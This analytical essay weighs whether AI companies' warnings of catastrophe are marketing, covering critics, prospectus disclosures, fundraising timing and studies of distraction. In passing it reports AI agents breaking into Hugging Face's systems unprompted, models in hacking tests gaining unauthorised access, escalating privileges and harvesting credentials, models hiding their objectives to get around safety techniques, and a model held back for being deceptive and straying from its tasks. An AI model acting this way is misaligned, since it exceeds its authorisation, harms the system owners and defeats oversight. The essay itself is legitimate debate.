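Some of Vinsel's 2021 essay is now out of date. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since he wrote it, when he thought enthusiasm for AI was already fading. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both eyeing trillion-dollar stock market listings. Investment on that scale proves that people are enthusiastic, though they could still be wrong. The technology has also changed. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers on their own initiative, which would have been a good example of a wishful worry in 2021.

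Criticism is criti-hype, in Vinsel's sense, only if the claims it repeats are exaggerated, so calling a warning about AI criti-hype doesn't show that it is overblown. Anyone who uses the word has to show the exaggeration first.

### How the word reached the developers

Others besides Vinsel have suspected AI's builders of using fear as marketing. Horgan suspected that Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, "rants" about superintelligent machines to market his own AI investments. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) also records the charge, aimed particularly at Musk, that people raise the alarm in public to increase sales or to win a technological arms race.

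The charge became common in 2023. In late March, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of AI researchers called for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. Brian Merchant responded that week in a Los Angeles Times column, *Afraid of AI?* (2023), whose full headline added that the startups selling AI want people to be afraid. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes him explaining that companies need not worry about scaring off customers when they are selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

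Vice used Vinsel's word to make this charge in 2023, in the introduction to a podcast about his essay. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* described criti-hype as a kind of "techno doomerism" and added that people tell you technology could ruin us all when they are selling something. Vice was writing about the sellers, while Vinsel had been writing about the people who believe them.

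The word became popular again in September 2026, after Coxon left Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour quoted Vinsel's definition and wrote that an industry which says its product could wipe out humanity is "exactly" what the term means. By 8 October the definition had changed too. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) defined criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech".

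Jones's definition is a much more serious accusation than Vinsel's. Vinsel's academics could feed hype without meaning to, and many would presumably have been upset to learn that they had. In Jones's version, the critic is also the seller and criticises himself on purpose. It is fairly easy to show that a warning makes AI sound impressive, but showing that somebody issued it for that reason takes evidence about the person.

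The original idea of criti-hype also fits developers less well than it fits academics. The critics Vinsel described learned about a technology from its promoters, whereas Amodei can look at test results to see what Anthropic's models can do. He could be relying on hype only if people inside the industry have come to believe their own publicity, as some critics think they have.

### Do they lie, fool themselves, or just get heard?

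People who call the warnings hype often do not say what they think has gone wrong, and the possible explanations have different implications for a listener. The speakers might be lying. They might believe what they say because it suits them. Or they might have formed their beliefs honestly, and the public hears so much from them because their message is profitable.

Jones comes closest to alleging lies, accusing "Tech Bros" of using disinformation to promote their products. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport offers a comparison that might seem to support Jones. Newport imagines Ford announcing in a glossy report that its popular pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" car companies exist. If Ford believed this, one would expect it to stop selling the trucks.

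But developers who think that somebody careless would otherwise build AI have a reason to keep building something they fear. As Seymour puts it, "the risk is the justification". That reasoning is convenient for them, but it means that their continuing to build AI is poor evidence that they are lying about the danger. Altman's 2015 post, which predates OpenAI, is some evidence that he was not lying. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* makes a similar point about Musk, who gave 10 million dollars to research on keeping AI beneficial two years before anyone made the arms-race accusation. The survey concludes that the conspiracy theory "falls flat". That conclusion holds for Musk at that time, but someone can donate sincerely to AI safety and later exaggerate the danger when he has a product to sell.

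Several of the harshest critics do not think the speakers are lying. Seymour does not doubt that people like Coxon and Hubinger believe everything they say. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) says in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that many of those who make such claims seem to believe them. Both critics are talking mainly about employees, however, and Coxon's sincerity is very little evidence of Altman's.

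Ball's own explanation is closer to self-deception. He argues in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond most people's comprehension, and has done it so well that the men "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He thinks they see AI as so dangerous precisely because it is the product of their genius. If he is right, evidence that they are sincere is no reason to consider them more reliable, because people who have deceived themselves are sincere too.

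Self-deception explains some beliefs better than others. A developer may be flattered to think that he has built something powerful, but hardly to think that he may be about to kill his own children. The most comfortable belief for him is probably that the danger is enormous and that he is the right person to manage it. Self-deception therefore accounts quite well for a company's confidence that it is more careful than its rivals, but less well for Hubinger's statement that Anthropic is trying to prevent extinction and has not yet solved the problem.

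The remaining explanation is that warnings can promote AI even if nobody is dishonest or deluded. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, says that the "doomsday handwringing" of Coxon and Amodei is part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) argues that well-meaning academics and campaigners with no shares in the industry can also promote corporate interests by accident when they talk about extinction, and that such talk benefits media companies too. Ball observes that predictions of doom or utopia will always get more clicks than descriptions of AI as a useful tool that also produces a lot of rubbish.

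To see the effect of this kind of filtering, suppose that 1,000 people work on AI and 50 of them have concluded, each for their own reasons, that it could cause extinction. Reporters want a dramatic story and companies are happy to supply one, so newspapers quote 40 of the 50 worried people and only 10 of the other 950. Among the 50 experts a reader sees quoted, 80 per cent fear extinction, compared with 5 per cent of everyone working on AI.

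Nobody in the example lied, and the filter does not weaken any worried person's reasons. Readers can judge each argument on its merits, regardless of newspaper coverage. But the filter misleads readers who go by how many worried people they see in the newspapers, and a survey of all 1,000 would serve them better. This explanation is also the closest to what Vinsel described, since his academics were mostly honest people whose topics happened to attract grants.

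The filter explanation depends on warnings benefiting the companies that make them, which critics assert more often than they measure. In their commercials, AI companies seem to prefer a different pitch. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency.

### What a motive can show

Proof that AI companies issue their warnings to make money would not show that AI is safe. Inferring safety from the companies' motive would commit what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, judging whether a claim is true by where it came from.

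C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, illustrated the point in the 1940s with the example of a man who does his accounts and announces that he has a large bank balance. His friends suspect wishful thinking. They can settle the matter only by doing the sum themselves, not by studying his psychology. His wishes matter only if the sum is wrong, in which case they may explain the error.

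Motives still matter, because they can give a listener an undercutting reason, which is a reason to stop relying on a piece of evidence. The philosopher John Pollock, who developed the idea, illustrated it with coloured light. A visitor sees a wall that looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. She no longer has good grounds for thinking the wall is red. But she has not learned that it is white, because a red wall would look red under the lamp too. She should go back to whatever she thought before she looked.

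Jones has an argument that does not depend on motives. He lists technology executives' failed predictions, such as Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would be gone within two years and Musk's forecast, fifteen years ago, that a man would walk on Mars within ten. A bad track record is a good reason for distrust, but these were promises about what technology would achieve, made by people who wanted it to succeed. They show mainly that executives are too optimistic. Jones also says that none of the dangers the industry warned about, including loss of control, has come to pass. But OpenAI's agents had already attacked targets that nobody assigned them, which is at least a small loss of control. Humanity's survival a month after a warning also does not refute a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years.

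An undercutting reason can push a listener's estimate below where it stood before the latest warning if the earlier estimate came from the same source. Suppose someone takes the idea of extinction by AI seriously only because he has heard AI companies talk about it for years. If he then learns that they would have said it whether or not it was true, he loses his reason for all of that belief, not just the part Amodei's last essay added. Prospect, the magazine that published Ball's second article, introduced it by calling the extinction story one "imposed by the AI industry itself". If that were true, most of the public would be in this position.

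The industry may well have made the idea of AI catastrophe famous, but it did not invent it. Turing and Wiener were worried long before the industry existed, and Ball himself mentions a 2014 book on superintelligence by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they and others warned against a race to build superhuman AI years before these companies were founded. They say they told Altman and Musk that starting OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger, and that they advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to build ever larger systems. The two run an institute devoted to the danger, so they have a stake in the idea, but no AI company was paying them to give these warnings.

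The best argument in Seymour's article doesn't depend on Anthropic having a profit motive. In the usual story, an AI picks up an unintended goal in training, then resists being switched off, hides its intentions and gathers resources because these help it reach the goal. Seymour replies that a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, has no more inner goals than a thermostat does. Researchers say it has a "goal" as a convenient way to describe a regular pattern in its behavior. A pattern cannot cause anything, he argues, so it cannot generate further goals such as self-preservation. He thinks criti-hype depends on confusing this descriptive sense of "goal" with an inner goal that causes behavior.

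If this is correct, it is a reason to think that the warning is false, not merely that the speaker is unreliable. But it probably proves less than Seymour wants. A thermostat turns on the heating without having an inner life. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face's engineers had the same breach to deal with whether or not the agents had goals in any deep sense. The danger is real if training sometimes produces systems that behave as though they were pursuing something nobody asked for, and that persist when people try to stop them, and experiments can test whether it does.

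People can also distrust the companies without accepting Seymour's conclusion. Eight days before his article appeared in Jacobin, the same socialist magazine published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). Lovely stated that AI poses existential risks, and that managing them will mean taking on the concentrated power of the AI industry.

### Listeners who cannot do the sum

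Yudkowsky and Soares tell people to study the arguments about AI instead of studying AI executives. This is Lewis's advice to do the sum, which here means working out whether anyone can create an AI that stays friendly after it has surpassed human intelligence.

Critics can fairly reply that people who cannot do that sum have to go by who is speaking, and that those who issue the warnings encourage this. Coxon wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. This claim is about other people's beliefs, so as evidence of danger it is only as good as their judgment. The US senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves say such things. Anyone who cites the speakers' expertise as a reason to believe them has little reason to object when others examine that expertise. Ball complains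 that almost nobody examined it and that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender's lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

Ball's most useful criticisms are about the speakers' evidence rather than their financial interests. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the attack by OpenAI's agents. Ball says he could have made up that story himself, with no inside knowledge. Ball also noticed that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10 per cent. A listener with no technical training can usefully ask any speaker, even a professor who owns no shares, what he has seen that outsiders have not and how he got his number.

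Sometimes the speaker hardly matters because other people have examined the same event. Amodei saw the Hugging Face attack as a sign of much worse to come, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blames poor security. According to Ball, she points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet, and that they could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Both agree that the agents got out and broke in, so a listener can accept that much without trusting either of them. They disagree about whether more careful engineers could keep preventing such attacks as the models improve, and knowing what Amodei stands to gain can't settle that.

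## Do catastrophe warnings help AI companies raise money and win customers?

Critics who call the warnings a sales pitch think that talk of catastrophe leads investors to invest, customers to buy and job applicants to accept offers. If they are right, outsiders should be able to see that companies warn more when they need money, that they warn most strongly in front of investors and customers, and that competitors copy them.

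### Danger as proof of power

AI companies have to raise enormous sums long before anyone knows whether the business will earn them back. An investor who thinks of AI as ordinary office software will not value an AI company at a trillion dollars, so the company needs him to believe AI will become far more than that. It cannot demonstrate a machine that does not exist yet, but when its chief executive says the machine might end civilisation, the investor infers that the people closest to it expect it to be immensely powerful. He then invests because of that expected power and gives less weight to the danger.

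Serazio asks what else all that capital would be paying for. He extends the argument to customers, saying that the investment pays off only if people let AI into every part of their working and private lives, which they will do only if they think it is good enough. He argues that a technology that could kill everyone sounds more than good enough. In June 2015, while he was helping to set up OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably destroy the world, but that some great companies would come first.

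*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers an academic version of the argument. Ordinary hype usually ends in disappointment when the product fails to do what its promoters said. "Deep hype" can keep investors excited for much longer because it concerns a future too distant and vague for anyone to check the promises. A company whose new kind of insulin fails will find it hard to recover, but one that promises general intelligence can miss a target and set another. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that venture capitalists who fund projects meant to protect humanity can present a risky bet as an ethical duty. The paper is theoretical and does not measure whether any investor paid more after hearing a warning.

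However, a promise makes AI sound just as powerful as a warning does. A company head who wants to impress investors can say that AI will cure most diseases, which doesn't alarm legislators or his staff. A warning is worth its disadvantages only if it persuades people whom the promise would not. It might, because it sounds like a reluctant admission, which people tend to believe. But it sounds that way only if the audience thinks the warning hurts the company, and many people have now heard that it doesn't.

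Warnings of catastrophe may also help AI companies recruit. Good AI researchers can choose between several well-paid jobs, and many would like to do something important. A company that warns of catastrophe is telling them that their work may affect whether humanity survives. This should attract people who take the danger seriously, and some of them will later object in public if they think the company is being reckless. Anthropic has seen both effects, since it employed Coxon until he resigned with a warning that made news around the world.

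### A reputation for responsibility

Warnings can also win customers who take the danger seriously. A bank that hands its customer records to an AI model cannot inspect the model for hidden faults, so it has to judge the maker. A maker that talks frankly about what could go wrong seems more honest and careful than one that does not, so the bank chooses it.

If a company uses warnings to attract investors and customers, we would expect it to warn about AI in general and reassure people about its own products. Anthropic does roughly that. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the founders' letter to prospective shareholders, which calls Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization" founded largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. When Coxon's warning threatened to overshadow the share sale, Anthropic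 promoted its safeguards as the strongest, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Even Hubinger, who had just said that AI could kill all humans, stressed that current models posed little risk. However, a company that really was more careful than its rivals would also say these things.

Acting responsibly can also lose a company customers. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against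 a wider purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors might pay less for its shares as a result. These disadvantages come from Anthropic's usage limits and corporate structure, though, and a company could issue warnings without adopting either.

People may also trust these warnings less than they used to. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed in September that almost every version of the AI companies' pitch now sounds suspicious. When they describe catastrophic risks while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics see hypocrisy or marketing. In the companies' defence, the article noted that they work with new models weeks before the public sees them.

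### Which executives warn

If warnings were an easy way to make a company more valuable, most companies with a large stake in AI would use them. Many of their leaders have instead played down the danger. In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta, whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. In June 2023, within days of the statement on extinction that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving, or arriving fast.

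Later that year a New Yorker writer told Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, about his dread of AI. Huang replied that AI worked no differently from a microwave. In April 2024 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote to shareholders that AI's benefits would astound everyone, and did not mention extinction.

The company heads who warn most often, including Altman and Amodei, who both gave warnings at the United Nations in September 2026, mostly lead companies that exist to build advanced AI, but the division is not perfect. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the 2023 statement. That same year, Google's head, Sundar Pichai, told *60 Minutes* that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. Elon Musk has warned about extinction for more than a decade and runs his own AI company.

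A defender of the marketing theory can say that Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have other things to sell, so they do not need investors to believe in superhuman machines and have more to lose from frightened customers. This argument is weaker for Nvidia, whose value rests largely on demand for AI chips. But Nvidia has its own reason to avoid talking about catastrophe, because governments that think AI is dangerous may restrict where it can sell its chips. This suggests that warnings can harm even companies that profit from excitement about AI.

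In 2014, Zuckerberg seems to have thought that catastrophe warnings, which critics now regard as advertising, could hurt his company. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a meeting that year at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to conclude that companies like Facebook would harm the world by pushing into AI.

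The simplest explanation for why some AI companies warn of catastrophe and others do not is probably what their founders believed. OpenAI and Anthropic were started by people who already thought AI might be catastrophic, and Altman had said so in print. Those beliefs can explain both why they started the companies and why they issue warnings. This does not prove that the warnings are bad for business, since the founders may have been lucky that their beliefs appealed to investors.

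Like AI executives, tobacco and nuclear executives wanted profits, but they did not warn that their products might kill everyone. In 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful, and decided to ask for more research. Kayser-Bril (2026) writes in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that companies have copied this method ever since, and that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He concludes that AI executives have found a radically new strategy. That may be true, but the profit motive, which every company shares, does not explain very well why only a few warn of catastrophe.

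### Do the warnings come when companies need money?

Comparing companies can't rule out that warnings help some of them and not others. Following the same people over time avoids that problem. If Altman and Amodei warn of catastrophe to raise money, they should do it most when they are raising it.

| Date | The company's finances | What its leaders said |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | OpenAI did not exist yet | Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence |
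| May 2023 | Anthropic had announced 450 million dollars of new investment a week earlier | Altman and Amodei signed the statement on extinction |
| September 2024 | OpenAI was nine days from announcing 6.6 billion dollars of new investment | Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* named changes in the job market as a drawback and did not mention extinction |
| October 2024 | Anthropic was six weeks from announcing another 4 billion dollars from Amazon | Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described how well things could go |
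| June 2026 | Anthropic had just sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus | Anthropic warned about AI that improves itself beyond human control |
| September 2026 | Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public | Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet |

The best evidence against the marketing theory is that Amodei and Altman published optimistic essays in autumn 2024, while their companies were seeking billions of dollars. Amodei wrote his partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Altman had begun to soften earlier. In November 2023 he said that he did not think everyone was going to go extinct, and that "it's going to be great". About a year later, when a Fox News interviewer asked him about AI telling humans they were no longer in charge, he replied that things did not seem to be heading that way.

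Altman may have changed his mind, or he may have decided that investors and officials preferred optimism. Some critics suspect the second, that he used fear of extinction to win early support for OpenAI and dropped it once safety got in the way of profit. They may be right, but their account implies that warnings stopped being useful to him as the sums involved grew, so it cannot also explain why he told the Security Council in 2026 that humanity could lose control of the future.

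The 2026 warnings fit the marketing theory much better, because they came as Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted the draft prospectus. That month it also proposed a way to enforce and monitor an optional pause in AI development, which Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* dismissed as a throwaway response to a looming apocalypse. Newport had lost patience with what he calls "doom trolling" after Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on self-improving AI. Amodei's September essay came ten weeks before the shares began trading.

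Another possible explanation is that Amodei was responding to events. He published his essay after the Hugging Face attack and four days after Coxon resigned, and Anthropic probably didn't choose when either happened. A sincere executive would have had more reason to worry in 2026 than in 2024.

AI companies have needed money so often that a few coincidences between warnings and fundraising are weak evidence of a financial motive, and a few exceptions are weak evidence against one. Suppose a company is raising money, or preparing to, in eight months of every twelve. Even if its chief executive chose the dates of his warnings at random, about two-thirds of them would fall in those months. The timing does rule out that these companies issue warnings whenever they want cash, but Anthropic may still have seen some advantage in warning people in 2026.

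### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public. An S-1 must include an account of the company's risks. According to Ortutay, Anthropic devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX, which also develops AI, devoted 38 of more than 250. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's. But length is a poor guide to danger, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words by the same count, and few people expect quantum computers to cause a catastrophe.

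The best-known sentence reports concerns, raised inside the company and by others, that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" under several conditions, such as a lack of appropriate safeguards. People on both sides of the argument cite it, some as a confession and others as a boast in legal language.

A warning of extinction in a company's risk disclosures is probably neither testimony against interest nor hype. A company that omits a serious risk may be sued by shareholders who lose money, whereas one that lists an unlikely risk loses very little, so lawyers list almost everything. If they would include extinction nine times in ten when they thought the danger was serious, and eight times in ten when they thought it was remote, its inclusion would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, making it very weak evidence that they thought the danger was serious.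 Chief executives, by contrast, publish essays voluntarily.

The law does not entirely explain the sentence, because other companies that sell AI had listed their shares without it. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. Part of the reason may be what its employees had already said. Before the filing, the website The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic played down the danger, its head of alignment science would be on the public record contradicting it, which a lawyer would want to avoid. If this is why the sentence is there, the prospectus should not count as evidence beyond Hubinger's warning, because it merely repeats that warning for legal protection.

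Other parts of the prospectus deserve more attention. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more passwords and similar credentials, changed system settings and looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. These claims are about things that have already happened. Anthropic is well placed to know whether they are true, could get into serious trouble if they were false, and has more reason to be embarrassed by them than by a remark about the fate of humanity.

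The same legal pressure makes reassurance more informative than it would be in a speech. Anthropic stated that it found no evidence that the four models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Shareholders could use that statement against Anthropic if it had evidence to the contrary, but the statement would be much less useful to them if Anthropic had not looked hard enough.

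Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who takes the danger of AI very seriously, read Anthropic's prospectus closely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he concluded that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats controlling AI as a fairly ordinary problem, and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, but a reader of the prospectus's sentence on existential risk would learn only that there were concerns. If talk of extinction attracts investors, a prospectus is an obvious place for it, since everyone who reads one is thinking of buying shares.

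This looks like the softening that biblical scholars treat as a sign of awkwardness when one gospel writer retells another's story. Somebody at Anthropic, or one of its advisers, apparently thought investors would prefer a calmer version. The evidence is not decisive, because investors could read Amodei's essays themselves and the company may have seen no need to repeat them.

But Anthropic did not need to warn of danger to suggest that its AI is powerful, because it could describe the power directly. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety. On the day of the share sale, he accused AI companies of warning the public about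 self-improving AI while boasting to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage". If his description is fair, investors heard more about the technology's advantages than the public did, and the warnings would be a by-product of the ability Anthropic is selling rather than a way to sell it.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. An S-1 was never meant to inform the public about those risks. It treats a disaster as a risk to the share price, so it is an unlikely place to find a company's views on human survival.

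### Two models held back

Newport argues that if AI companies truly believe their products could destroy humanity, the only moral response is to stop at once and use all their resources to stop everyone else. Otherwise, in Newport's view, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. Stopping would be a costly signal, but none of the companies has stopped.

David Krueger, who was working on the dangers of AI before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, told Canadian members of parliament that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", although company heads may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He thinks the company heads are desperate, believing that they are a few years from building something that scares them. In his account, they would like somebody to step in and defuse the race, but mostly do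 not expect that to happen. A person in that position would warn everyone and keep building, which is the behavior Newport finds absurd.

Newport has partly moved away from the idea that the warnings are calculated. By September, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he was complaining that the companies' ideological commitments seemed to make them incapable of giving up "dread and fear". If they cannot stop talking about doom even when it is unwise, marketing is not the main reason they do it.

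Companies can also send smaller signals by holding back a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Both companies gave up sales, at least for a while, so these decisions ought to be better evidence than speeches.

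In Anthropic's favour, withholding its best model gave competitors time to catch up and kept the model from the customers who would have paid most for it. The company also let selected partners use the model to look for flaws in their own software. Those partners could check whether it was as capable as Anthropic said, so inventing the danger would have been a foolish risk.

Sceptics can answer that calling a product too dangerous to sell is better publicity than any advertisement. The sacrifice may also have been smaller than it looked. Running a very large model takes a lot of computing power, and Mills reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had underestimated how much it would need. A company that could not have served every customer gives up less by turning most of them away. Spence's test is whether a company that saw no danger would have found the decision too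 expensive, and one with limited computing power and a share sale to prepare for might not have.

Advertising danger can also hurt a company by inviting government restrictions. In June the US government used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, called the government's power to shut the company down a problem for its plans to sell shares. The government may have had several reasons, but a company that describes its model as a powerful weapon should expect officials to treat it as dangerous.

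OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is harder to explain as publicity. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. These faults mostly make it sound like a bad product, whereas calling a model too powerful may flatter its maker.

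OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is weak evidence that it fears a catastrophe. Customers do not want software that lies to them and strays from its task, so a company that cared only about money might have made the same decision. OpenAI still had earlier models to sell, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay cost it weeks of sales from one model. The delay suggests that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but it reveals little about what the company's leaders think could happen to humanity.

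Amodei made a larger promise when Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Direct Message News, he said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will remain under human control. Mowshowitz had taken the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The promise will become a costly signal if Anthropic delays an important model while a rival overtakes it.

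### Attention drawn away from present harms

Some critics think the warnings help companies even if they bring in no sales. On this view, the companies already face complaints about biased software, deepfakes and invasions of privacy, and laws to deal with these would cost them money. Talk of extinction makes such problems look small and moves the discussion to machines that do not exist yet, which the companies can claim to know more about than anyone else.

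Kayser-Bril dates the change to 2023. He found no mention of societal collapse in a 2016 US government document on AI or a 2021 European Commission one. In March 2023 Musk and others called for a pause on new language models, but Kayser-Bril notes that none of the executives who signed the call paused their own work. By September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the statement on extinction. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. Some months after that, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He compares this to Musk's promotion in 2013 of the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory. He says Musk promoted it to stop plans for a high-speed train in California.

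Von der Leyen adopted the industry's language, but the order of events does not show that this language changed her policy. In 2023, governments were also considering newly capable chatbots and hearing from lobbyists who talked about competitiveness, not extinction. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story was working and used it than that they had planned it.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument as the claim that talk of existential risk has four effects and that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

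The first supposed effect of catastrophe warnings is more hype and investment. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings caused the increase. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and worried everyone else, so investment and fear grew together. Even if warnings did bring in money, some of it could pay for work on present problems.

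The second is that technology executives dominate the debate and argue for regulating themselves. They are prominent, but so were tobacco and energy executives, whose influence came from wealth, not from predicting disaster. The third is that companies steer public discussion towards future risks. The paper found limited evidence for this and some against it. In February 2024 Google took its Gemini image generator offline because it had produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Google would have had little reason to do so if talk of extinction could make people forget such problems.

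The fourth claimed effect is that politicians concentrate on future AI. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom did the opposite, signing laws on deepfakes and vetoing a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention to one danger always reduces attention to another. They accept there could be some trade-offs, but conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported.

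The paper identifies gaps in the argument but does less to fill them. Its point that nobody has shown warnings to increase investment is different from a finding that they don't. Most of its political examples come from the United States, while Kayser-Bril's main example is European. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 call for a pause and has an obvious stake in whether such campaigns do harm.

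Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described the harm it does now, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned people much more.

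This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people can worry about only one AI risk at a time. It is weaker evidence about politicians and editors, because their time is limited. A minister can worry equally about deepfakes and extinction but still be able to introduce only one bill this year. The experiments also measured only what people felt after reading a few headlines, so they don't show the effect of reading such headlines for three years.

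### How investors and customers reacted

Anthropic's share sale is the closest thing to a direct test of how investors respond to catastrophe warnings. On 19 November 2026, after two months of headlines about extinction, the company sold 980 million shares at 83 dollars each. It raised 81.3 billion dollars, passing the record of 75 billion that SpaceX had set in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on a day when US share indexes reached seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At the close, the company was valued at 1.3 trillion dollars (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*).

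So the warnings did not ruin the sale, but it is unclear whether they helped. The valuation of 1.3 trillion dollars looks like a success next to the 965 billion at which private investors had valued Anthropic earlier in the year. But *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, bettors on the website Polymarket gave Anthropic about a 60 per cent chance of being worth at least 2 trillion on its first day, and by that standard 1.3 trillion was a poor result.

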